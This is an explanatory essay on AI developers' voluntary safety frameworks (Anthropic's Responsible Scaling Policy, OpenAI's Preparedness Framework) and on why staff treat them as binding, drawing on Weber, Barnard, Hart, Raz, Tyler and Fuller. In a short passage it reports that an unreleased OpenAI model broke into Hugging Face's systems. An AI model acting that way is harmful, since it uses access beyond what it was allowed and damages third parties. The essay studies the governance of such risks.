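# How AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Frameworks Gain Authority With Staff and Outsiders

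## What are these frameworks, and what would it mean for one to have authority?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks, and what safeguards it will apply if the tests find dangerous abilities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers only "severe harm" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP. Lesser harms, such as the use of chatbots for political manipulation, fall under other policies.

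These documents are voluntary. No government ordered Anthropic to write the first one in 2023, and although a few statutes now refer to frameworks, the companies still choose most of what goes into them and can change them. So it isn't obvious why an employee in a hurry to launch a product should feel bound by one, or why anyone outside the company should count on it.

### The if-then design

Anthropic built the first RSP from what it calls conditional, or if-then, commitments, which tied safeguards to a model's abilities rather than to dates. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, wrote that the original problem was how to deal with risks that did not exist yet but could appear quickly. In September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. Nobody knew when a model would be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and guarding a chatbot as if it already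 could would have made little sense.

The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. The "then" is a set of stronger safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025.

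A framework also has to specify what the developer will do if a model is ready before its safeguards are. Otherwise, it is just a list of planned security work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a 2026 rewrite, restated the company's original public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

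OpenAI's rules on hacking show how a framework works. The company tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft, have safeguards against malicious users ready before release, and have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself ready before large-scale internal use. If the safeguards aren't good enough, OpenAI must delay the release.

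A model counts as Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human involvement. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Delaying the release is no longer enough at this level, because such a model might attack OpenAI's own infrastructure.

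A test score alone doesn't trigger any of this. OpenAI runs automated tests with pre-set indicative scores and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. It then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision.

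### From one framework to a dozen

Anthropic released the RSP on September 19, 2023, and it was the first policy of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as a "living document". Anthropic also uses that phrase for the RSP.

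Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before a summit that the British and South Korean governments co-hosted in Seoul. At the summit, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carried no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

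*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025, and found that the number had more than doubled during that year. The Seoul deadline probably explains a good part of the increase. Anthropic partly credits its own example, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the RSP. That may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it, because all three companies had the same worries about the same technology.

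Both of the oldest frameworks have changed substantially since. The RSP reached version 3.4, its ninth version, in July 2026. Five of the nine date from 2026, starting with a complete rewrite in February that separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a companion document for Californian and European law, while stating that the framework "remains the foundation".

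Then, in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has since also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

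### One company in every role

In most regulated industries, a legislature or an agency writes the rules, the firm follows them, an inspector checks compliance, and a court settles disputes. An AI developer with a safety framework does nearly all of this itself.

Anthropic's arrangements are the more detailed of the two. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses some of the company's directors. The officer also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and receives reports of violations, though staff can choose another recipient. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether an assessment of the company's risks is adequate. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic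 followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

A case in August 2026 showed how much the framework leaves to interpretation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring, and described these as steps to let further development happen safely. One can argue that this was compatible with the rule to "halt further development", since failing to rule out an ability is not the same as finding it, and the stricter controls might themselves count as the missing Critical standard. One can also argue that a rule about extreme dangers ought to apply as soon as the company cannot exclude them. In Version 2, OpenAI also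 wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not discuss the halt rule in its announcement, and the framework does not appoint anyone outside the company to decide which reading is correct.

Anthropic has had to judge its own lapses. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still lists where it fell short in the RSP's first year. For instance, it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. A company bent on hiding its failures would not have published this list, but Anthropic also decided for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk and, in October 2024, lengthened the interval from three months to six. The change may well have been sensible, since Anthropic had found that the short deadline led to rushed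 testing.

Outside reviewers with good access do not always reach the company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define in a workable way.

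Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more sympathetic Effective Altruism Forum essay written from the company's side, also concedes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. It says Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones, but grants that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

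A rule can still have force when someone has the power to amend it. Legislatures can repeal nearly any statute, yet most people obey a statute until it is repealed. A framework's authority likewise depends on whether it settles any decisions while it is in force.

### An engineer and a missing safeguard

Suppose an engineer is ready to release a new model. The Safety Advisory Group has found that it crosses the High threshold for cybersecurity, and the filter that should stop malicious users has not yet passed its tests. The safety team tells the engineer that the launch must wait three weeks, and the engineer waits.

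Perhaps the engineer expects to lose a bonus or a job for releasing the model. This is compliance out of fear of punishment, and it lasts only while somebody is watching, so the engineer would release the model if the release system went unmonitored one weekend.

Or perhaps the engineer has read the test results and thinks that releasing the model without a filter would be reckless. Then the framework has added very little, because this engineer would have waited without it. The engineer's reason for waiting also lasts only as long as their opinion does. It would disappear if a colleague showed that the filter blocks nothing a hacker couldn't already do with existing tools.

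Now suppose that the engineer thinks the filter is useless and knows that nobody would notice its absence, but waits anyway because the framework requires a working filter. The framework has authority over this engineer, in the sense that people follow a rule because it is the rule, even when they would have decided otherwise. Theories of organisations differ on where such deference comes from. This kind of authority survives disagreement and needs no supervisor, but it ends when the rule is properly amended. If the board dropped the filter requirement, the engineer could release the model the same day with a clear conscience.

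An outside observer could not tell these engineers apart, because in every version the model comes out three weeks late. They behave differently only when supervision lapses or when the rule conflicts with what they think best. So a record of delayed launches is weaker evidence of authority than it seems.

OpenAI provided a real example in August 2026, when it was holding up training work that did not meet its new security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying of the time needed to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. So requirements do stop work, but neither statement explains why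 staff complied. "Unable" might mean only that the computers would not run the jobs, in which case the engineers had nothing to decide.

Suppose the chief executive orders the launch for today, with or without the filter. An engineer who complies at once was probably following the framework only because management wanted it followed, whereas one who first asks whether the board has changed the policy is treating the framework as binding on the chief executive too. This distinction is not easy to draw under OpenAI's framework. A model at the High level "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, but leadership accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

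Credibility is the degree to which outsiders have reason to expect that the company will keep its promise. A bank that plans to use the model wants to know whether the launch will wait for the filter. It has no particular interest in why the engineer waits, even if the reason is fear. A framework can have authority without credibility if the staff would never break it but outsiders have no way to know that. Outsiders may also believe in a well-written framework that hardly anyone inside the company has opened since it came out, in which case it has credibility without authority.

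### Who has to be convinced

From the start, Anthropic wanted the RSP to have influence both inside and outside the company. Internally, it was supposed to be a "forcing function", something that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off, because safeguards would be required for training and launching models. Externally, Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which other developers would introduce similar policies.

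Inside the company, a framework's audience is the staff and the board. Staff need to know what the rule is and whether the company is following it. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. Directors need a standard to hold executives to. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report whenever the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

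Regulators and the public know much less. Information about the technology's risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Customers have narrower concerns. A biology laboratory may want to know whether it can get an exemption from the filters that block dangerous questions. Investors could lose money if a framework halts a profitable model, or if a weak framework fails to prevent a disaster. Anthropic was courting them in late 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

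Rivals are the most awkward audience because some of the companies' promises depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's clause, by contrast, applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying its own models if necessary. This particular promise does not apply without that evidence, and much of what one developer knows about another's safeguards comes from what the other has chosen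 to publish.

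## Why would an employee treat a company rule as binding?

Sociologists, philosophers, psychologists and at least one business executive have tried to explain why people defer to rules they disagree with. Most were writing about governments, courts or ordinary offices, so their ideas need some adjustment to fit an AI developer. Most were also trying to explain why people defer, not whether they should.

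### Obeying the office

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known answer in *Economy and Society* (1922). He accepted that people obey out of fear, habit and self-interest, but thought these motives too unreliable to support a system of rule for long. He observed that rulers therefore try to foster the belief that their rule is legitimate.

Weber sorted such beliefs into three pure types, which real organisations mix. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief or a lord because custom has long put such a person in charge. Under charismatic authority, they follow someone they regard as extraordinary, such as a prophet or a war hero. Under legal authority, they accept rules because the proper body enacted them by the proper procedure. They obey officials, who are also subject to the rules, only within the powers the rules give them.

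Tradition gives little authority to a document that dates from 2023, although a framework can build on engineers' older customs of testing and code review. An engineer devoted to a charismatic founder delays the launch because the founder cares about safety, and will release the model as soon as the founder says so. Weber also studied how such devotion turns into routine once the leader is gone. An engineer who believes in legal authority asks whether the board has amended the framework, because the chief executive's office has limited powers.

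Weber never really explained why a correct procedure should convince anyone. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber had reduced legitimacy to whatever people happen to believe, as if a government that loses it only had bad public relations. A Weberian can reply that obedience depends on the belief, whether or not it is true. An engineer who wrongly thinks that the board approved the filter rule will wait just as long as one who is right. That seems correct, but it doesn't explain how a company can produce the belief.

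Having formal rules also doesn't set one employer apart from another. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, cited surveys in which over 74 percent of employees worked in establishments with written job descriptions, and 80 percent in ones with rules and procedures manuals. Researchers disagreed about how such formal rules affect employees. Some thought they stifle and demotivate people, while others thought they clarify responsibilities and help people to be effective. Both could be true of safety frameworks. An engineer may be glad of a rule that settles who decides about the filter, and resent one that adds paperwork.

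### The subordinate's consent

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it as governing what they do. On this view, an order that staff ignore has no authority over them, whatever the sender's rank.

Barnard gave four conditions for accepting an order: the recipient must understand it, believe it fits the organisation's purpose, believe it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and be able to carry it out. An instruction to hold the launch until the filter passes its tests is easy to understand, but OpenAI's rule about halting development is harder, as the Astra case showed. Whether an engineer believes a delay fits the company's purpose depends on whether they think that purpose is to build AI safely or to stay ahead of competitors. Waiting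 three weeks might cost the engineer a bonus, but they also have an interest in keeping a good job and their colleagues' respect. A framework fails the last condition if it requires tests that nobody has the time or computing power to run.

Hardly anyone works through such a list each time a message arrives. Barnard explained this with a "zone of indifference". Orders range from plainly unacceptable to plainly acceptable, and people follow those within the zone without asking whether they have authority. The more someone gets out of a job relative to what it demands, the wider the zone. Colleagues help to keep it wide, because people who benefit from an organisation tend to disapprove of anyone who questions its routine orders. A short delay to a minor release probably falls within the zone for most engineers, but an indefinite halt to the company's best model might not, especially for staff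 who own shares.

Critics have found Barnard's account too comfortable for management. *Incorporating the contrary*, a study of his sociology, argues that he set up his concepts to legitimate the dominance of formal organisation in society. Theilmann (2022), in *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard*, calls Barnard's perspective overly functionalist, meaning roughly that he relied too much on explaining parts of an organisation by how they help it run smoothly. An employee with a mortgage and no other job offer may "accept" a great deal. Barnard's defenders can answer that acceptance can matter even when it is not freely given. A threat to fire an engineer works only if someone else will carry it out, and a company whose researchers can easily move to a competitor has to care what they will put up with.

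Indifference is a poor foundation for safety because an engineer who is indifferent to the content of orders will follow an order to launch without the filter as well as an order to wait for it. According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe nearly two decades after his book that moral responsibility and accountability might guide people in organisations better than executive authority. The article proposes "ethical acceptance" in place of self-interested indifference. An engineer who accepted orders on this basis would wait out of a sense of responsibility for the company's purposes, and would find an order to ignore the filter much harder to accept than an order to delay.

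### Seeing the rule from the inside

Acceptance can still sound like a private decision, whereas rules usually belong to a group. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961), starting with a gunman who demands money. The victim is obliged to hand it over, in the sense that he has no sensible alternative, but nobody would say he had an obligation to do so. Rules must therefore involve more than threats.

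Hart distinguished rules from shared habits by how people respond to someone who departs from them. In his example of a habit, most members of a group go to the cinema every Saturday, but nobody thinks worse of a person who stays at home. If the group has a rule that men must take off their hats in church, a man who keeps his on can expect criticism, which the others consider justified. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. People who take it use the rule as a standard for judging their own conduct as well as other people's. They need not think the rule morally good, and may accept it because of their long-term interests, because they inherited it, or because they want to do as others do.

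Hart compared someone who lacks the internal point of view to an observer at a traffic light, who learns to predict that cars will stop on red but misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. An outsider who counts an AI company's delayed launches is in much the same position. To learn more, the outsider would have to hear what people say when an engineer suggests skipping the filter. A colleague who replies "We can't ship this, the filter hasn't passed" is appealing to a rule, rather than making a prediction such as "You'll get caught." If the engineer accepts this as a reason and backs down, both share the internal point of view.

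Staff also need some way to tell which documents are binding. A large company produces policies, mission statements, blog posts and messages from the chief executive, and these can conflict. Hart calls the shared test for identifying valid rules the rule of recognition. In Britain, the central test was that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. This was the test because judges and other officials used it, not because a statute established it. A company's rule of recognition might be that board-approved policy prevails, or that the chief executive's latest message does. Staff may not know which rule applies until the chief executive orders a launch that the framework forbids.

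In Hart's view, a legal system can exist even if ordinary citizens merely obey, as long as its officials accept the rules for making, identifying and applying law as standards they ought to follow, which he called taking the "internal point of view". He warned that citizens who obey so passively might come to great harm. In an AI company, the "officials" would be the executives, the members of the safety committee and the managers who sign off on launches. So a framework might work well even if most engineers have never thought about it, but it would work badly if the executives saw it as publicity, even if the engineers revered it.

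The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that judges often disagree about what makes something law in the first place, which they could not do if a shared test settled it. The two readings of OpenAI's halt rule are a small example of such disagreement, since one is based on the rule's wording and the other on its purpose. Hart answered that rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, where officials must use discretion. This answer works well for a legal system, which settles a huge number of easy cases every day. It is less reassuring for frameworks, because their most important rules have come up only a few times, in cases that tended to lie near the edge.

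### When deferring is the better bet

Hart described people who treat a rule as a reason to act. His former student Joseph Raz asked when they are right to do so. Raz's theory therefore concerns whether authority is justified, not only whether people believe it is.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz used the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the reasons on each side and decides. The two are then supposed to act on the decision instead of their own views of the dispute. If each of them kept weighing the original reasons and counted the decision as just one more, there would have been no point in going to an arbitrator.

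Raz called a reason of this kind pre-emptive, because it replaces some of the other reasons instead of adding to them. If the framework's requirement were an ordinary reason for waiting, with a weight of five, and the engineer gave the benefit of launching today a weight of six, the engineer would launch. So would anyone else who was excited enough about a product. If the requirement is pre-emptive, the engineer's opinion of the filter does not count. The only reasons that can still count against it are those that the safety committee was not supposed to settle, such as an emergency that the framework did not foresee.

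Raz held that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. His "normal justification thesis" adds that a person normally has authority over others if they would act on those reasons more successfully by following that person's directives than by judging each case themselves. Suppose engineers who judge filters for themselves get three launches in ten wrong, and the safety committee gets one in ten wrong. An engineer who cares only about making good decisions would then do better to defer, even knowing that the committee will sometimes be mistaken. There is reason to expect such a gap, because the committee sees test results from many models, can consult outside experts, and has less at stake in any particular launch.

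A committee of executives who all want to release the product would not have this advantage. Authority can also vary by employee. A committee could have authority over most of the staff on questions of biology but not over a virologist who understands the tests better than its members do.

Raz argued that people can refuse to follow clear mistakes without rechecking every decision. He was replying to the objection that it's irrational to ignore what you know, as an engineer would by deferring to a committee that has surely blundered. He distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up a long column of whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A much larger mistake might stay hidden until someone redoes the entire sum. So the engineer may speak up on finding that the committee tested the wrong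 version of the model, but should still defer on the close question of how much the filter helps.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that Raz had shown only when it is wise to follow someone, which doesn't give that person any right to demand it. A brilliant financial adviser, for example, can't order you to buy bonds. Darwall's objection seems right in general, but it is less of a problem inside a company, where the employment contract already gives some people the right to issue instructions. The difficulty there is that both the committee and the chief executive have this right. Under Raz's test, an employee should follow whichever of them is more likely to judge the danger correctly.

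All this yields a prediction only if we also assume that staff can tell, at least roughly, whether the committee judges better than they do. They may not be able to, because catastrophes are rare and so the committee has no long record of right and wrong judgments to inspect.

### What employees say about themselves

In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2005) surveyed people to compare two ways a company can get its rules followed. Under what Tyler called command-and-control, managers watch the staff and reward or punish them. Self-regulation relies instead on whether employees judge the company's rules and leaders to be legitimate and its values to match their own.

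Tyler traced both judgments largely to procedural justice, which is the fairness of how decisions are made, not of who benefits. Employees notice whether decision-makers are neutral, use facts and apply rules consistently, and whether they treat people politely and with concern for their rights. They learn this from the company's formal procedures and their own supervisors. According to Tyler, fair treatment shows people that they have standing in the group, which leads them to identify with it and then take responsibility for following its rules.

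Tyler and Steven Blader tested the theory in two studies published in 2005. In the first, 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank filled in confidential questionnaires. The average respondent was 42 years old, had worked there for 13 years and earned $84,000, according to the researchers' summary for NYU Stern. Respondents rated how often they followed company policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they neglected the rules. To measure legitimacy, the researchers asked how much respondents agreed with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". To measure sanctions, they asked how much attention supervisors paid to rule-following and how much getting caught would hurt. They also combined these two answers, in case punishment matters only when it seems likely.

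Among the bankers, legitimacy was much more strongly associated with compliance than expected gains and losses were. In a later analysis of the same data, Tyler reported standardised coefficients, which show how strongly two things are related when other factors in the model stay fixed, with zero meaning no relationship. Legitimacy had a coefficient of 0.28 for compliance in general and 0.37 for voluntary acceptance of the rules. The coefficients for expected gains and losses were 0.02 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the two factors explained 8 percent of the variation in compliance and 14 percent of the variation in voluntary acceptance. If the factors don't overlap much, squaring a coefficient roughly gives the share of variation that factor explains by itself. By that measure, legitimacy accounts for nearly all of the 8 and 14 percent, while expected gains and losses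 explain less than half of one percent of the variation in either outcome.

That also leaves at least 86 percent of the variation unexplained, so nobody could use these answers to predict what a particular engineer will do. The figure for sanctions also varies between studies. Tyler and Blader had estimated from earlier workplace research that incentives explain around ten percent of the variation in employee behaviour.

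The second study was much larger, covering 4,430 employees and 831 supervisors across many companies and industries, according to Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*. This time, people who expected their supervisors to notice rule-breaking did report following the rules more. Legitimacy and shared values still had more influence than monitoring and sanctions on whether people followed rules when unobserved and whether they broke them. But monitoring and sanctions had more influence on ordinary compliance, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Blader and Tyler also analyzed the supervisors' ratings to avoid relying on employees' self-reports, and concluded that sanctions generally mattered less than values.

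Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, gave anonymous questionnaires to police officers, federal agents and soldiers, including American soldiers on active duty in Iraq. People in these jobs have a lot of power and often work without close supervision. Their rule-following again went with legitimacy and moral agreement, and the fairness of the organisation's procedures was central.

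This suggests that how the safety committee handled the case matters more to the engineer than the outcome. Among the bankers, fair procedure predicted whether people saw the rules as legitimate (coefficient 0.32), while getting a good or fair outcome did not. An engineer who lost after presenting evidence against the filter and receiving a reasoned answer would probably wait, but one who heard that a product the chief executive favoured had shipped without a filter last month might well not wait.

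### How far the surveys can be trusted

Surveys of this kind have well-known weaknesses. People who like to think of themselves as loyal may exaggerate both their respect for the rules and their obedience to them, which would produce a spurious correlation. Supervisors' ratings help, but supervisors can't see how people behave when unsupervised, which is the behaviour at issue. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who have followed a rule for years may come to regard it as legitimate.

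Studies that follow people over time are more convincing on this point. Laufer and colleagues surveyed bank employees before and after the bank introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees still reported seeing less misconduct and intending to behave more ethically than before the training. They also placed more importance on the bank's stated values at first, but this effect had faded after the second year.

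The low figures for sanctions probably understate the effect of sanctions. If everyone at a bank expects to lose their job for serious misconduct, a survey can't detect the effect of that expectation, because it hardly varies between employees. Tyler (2014), in *Reducing corporate criminality*, admits that nobody knows how much companies would break the law without the risk of punishment. He adds that legitimacy and coercion usually exist side by side, and that the balance between them is what matters. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, question whether the two are rivals. They argue that legal penalties deter people partly by expressing social condemnation, and that organisations shape the setting in which employees make mostly intuitive decisions. If so, firing someone for skipping a filter would both frighten the other engineers and show them that the company takes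 the filter seriously.

A bank's work rules are also very different from a framework that is supposed to restrain a company's own leaders. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* reports that researchers have made far fewer attempts to explain corporate obedience in this way than to explain the behaviour of individual offenders. Tyler assumed that managers want the rules followed, and explicitly set aside cases in which leaders create an unethical climate for personal profit. The survey item about disobeying one's supervisor has the same limitation, because an engineer who strongly agrees with it will delay a launch only if the supervisor enforces the framework.

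Legitimacy can make people obey terrible orders. Tyler, Callahan and Frost describe how military training overcomes soldiers' reluctance to kill by presenting violence as approved by the authorities, which leads soldiers to treat their own moral values as irrelevant. Tyler would presumably reply that legitimacy is only half of his theory, and that employees who share the company's declared values have grounds for resisting orders that violate them. That is plausible, but in the surveys legitimacy and shared values mostly encouraged the same behavior, so they provide little evidence about an engineer for whom the two conflict.

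### Can a company bind itself?

All of these accounts face the same problem when the company that makes the rule can also repeal it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign can't be subject to its own laws, because "he that can bind, can release". If that holds for companies, then a framework only describes what the leadership currently wants, and the engineer who asks about the board's amendment procedure is wrong to think it binds the leadership.

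Hart thought Hobbes's view confuses laws with orders. An order is normally meant for someone else, but a statute can apply to the people who voted for it. Members of parliament pay the taxes they enact, since they make the law in their official capacity and are subject to it as private persons. A promise also binds the person who makes it. Lawmakers and people who make promises can bind themselves because existing rules determine who can create an obligation and how.

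Those other rules also limit change. Hart pointed out that legal limits on a legislature usually take away its power to make certain laws, or to make them in certain ways, rather than impose duties on it. Anthropic's amendment procedure works the same way on a smaller scale. If the chief executive simply announced that the company no longer needed a certain safeguard, the policy would not change, and staff who ignored the announcement would be following the rules.

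The procedure is reassuring only to the extent that the people who accept it would insist on it. A board could promise never to weaken the framework, and then repeal the promise. Hart discussed the same puzzle about the British Parliament. Its unlimited power could mean that it can repeal anything at any time, or that it can permanently limit its own power. He thought the answer depends on what courts and officials accept, not on logic.

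Interpretation may be a bigger loophole than amendment. Hart imagined a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling may be just as final, but the scorer is trying to apply a rule, and players can still say the ruling was wrong. OpenAI's leadership has the final say over safeguards, but that alone doesn't turn the Preparedness Framework into scorer's discretion. It would become so if nobody in the company could sensibly say, "They approved the launch, but the safeguards weren't sufficient."

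Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher and Hart's great opponent, was more interested in how rule-makers behave over time. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told the story of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight different ways. Among other things, Rex revises his code so often that his subjects can't keep up with it, and then, as judge, decides cases in ways that have nothing to do with the code. Fuller drew eight principles from these failures. One is constancy, meaning that rules should not change so often that people can't guide their conduct by them. Another is congruence between the declared rules and what officials actually do. (Sociologists who study organisations call a gap of this sort decoupling.)

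Fuller did not think constancy could be a strict limit, and for AI it can't be, since a company that learns its tests are useless ought to change them. The timing and effect of a change seem to matter more than the number of versions. If the board studies how filters perform and repeals the filter requirement a year before anyone needs it, the engineer has a new rule. But if the board repeals it on the morning of the launch, for that launch only, the engineer learns that the board will drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient, even though the board followed its procedure perfectly.

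Fuller cared about congruence because he saw law as reciprocal. Citizens follow the rules, and in return the government judges them by those rules and no others. He doubted that this applies inside a firm. In the 1969 edition of his book, he contrasted law with "managerial direction", in which subordinates follow instructions to serve their superior's purposes. A manager who departs from an earlier instruction wrongs nobody, and the staff follow the new one. Most company policies are surely like this. Nobody feels betrayed when the boss waives the rule about travel bookings. But Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks partly to restrain their own launches, and published them for outsiders to read. Whether employees see these documents as law or as another instruction from management is an open and probably important question.

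Some evidence suggests that Fuller's principles matter in ordinary workplaces too. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry et al., 2018) found that people follow rules more when the rules are written down and consistent. *Green Tape and Public Employee Rule Abidance* (DeHart-Davis, 2009) looked for features of the rules, rather than of the employees, that lead employees to cooperate.

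Hart did not accept that Fuller's principles were a kind of morality. He compared them to the principles of good poisoning, which also help people do something effectively without making it right. A lax framework that never changed and that every executive obeyed would satisfy Fuller's principles without protecting anyone. Fuller believed that people with bad aims rarely find it convenient to govern by clear, public and steady rules, but he offered little evidence for this.

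### What the accounts predict

Each of these ideas leads to expectations that the record of the frameworks could contradict.

| Account | What it predicts about safety frameworks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weber (legal authority) | Staff follow a framework because the proper body adopted it, and ask for a formal amendment when an executive orders something else. | Staff put a founder's word above the adopted text, or disregard rules that they know the board adopted correctly. |
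| Barnard | Staff accept clear and cheap restrictions without question. Resistance grows as a restriction threatens their pay or what they see as the company's purpose. | Staff willingly uphold long and costly halts, or resist small delays as much as large ones. |
| Hart | A framework works if the people who decide on launches cite it as a reason, criticise breaches of it (including their own) and agree on which document counts. | A framework keeps settling decisions although executives privately treat it as publicity, or fails although they accept it. |
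| Raz | Staff defer to a safety committee that has better evidence and weaker conflicts of interest than they have, except where it makes a clear mistake. | Staff defer just as readily to a badly informed or conflicted committee, or keep overriding one that they know judges better. |
| Tyler | Staff who consider decisions fair and consistent follow the rules when unobserved, even after losing an argument. Penalties matter less. | Rule-following rises and falls with monitoring and penalties, whatever staff think of the process. |
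| Fuller | Staff take a framework less seriously after last-minute amendments, or after leaders depart from it without consequences. | Staff go on treating the framework as binding after repeated changes of convenience or exceptions for leaders. |

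## How does a framework reach day-to-day decisions?

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is too vague for an engineer to implement. Before this requirement constrains anyone, someone has to decide whether it applies to the model in question and turn it into work that can pass or fail a test.

OpenAI applies its framework to day-to-day decisions through two internal reports. The Capabilities Report presents a model's test results to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. The report also sets out the safeguards for each one, how to test them, and what scores they must reach. An engineer working on a filter, for example, has to get it to the required score.

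Most launches probably involve much less. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, and the group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Most of its requests should therefore stay inside what Barnard called the zone of indifference, and staff may go a long time without seeing the framework stop anything.

In unclear cases, the group decides whether the framework covers a model at all, which is a considerable power for a body that the leadership appoints. Members serve one-year terms that the leadership can renew, and the leadership also picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. The chief executive can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Raz would want a committee with better evidence than the staff and less at stake in the launch. This committee has the evidence, but its independence is weak.

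### Anthropic's officer and the Risk Report

Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, much of the job of applying its framework to daily decisions. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, makes sure safety work gets enough resources, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Without the contract review, a sales team could promise a partner something the safety team would later have to refuse.

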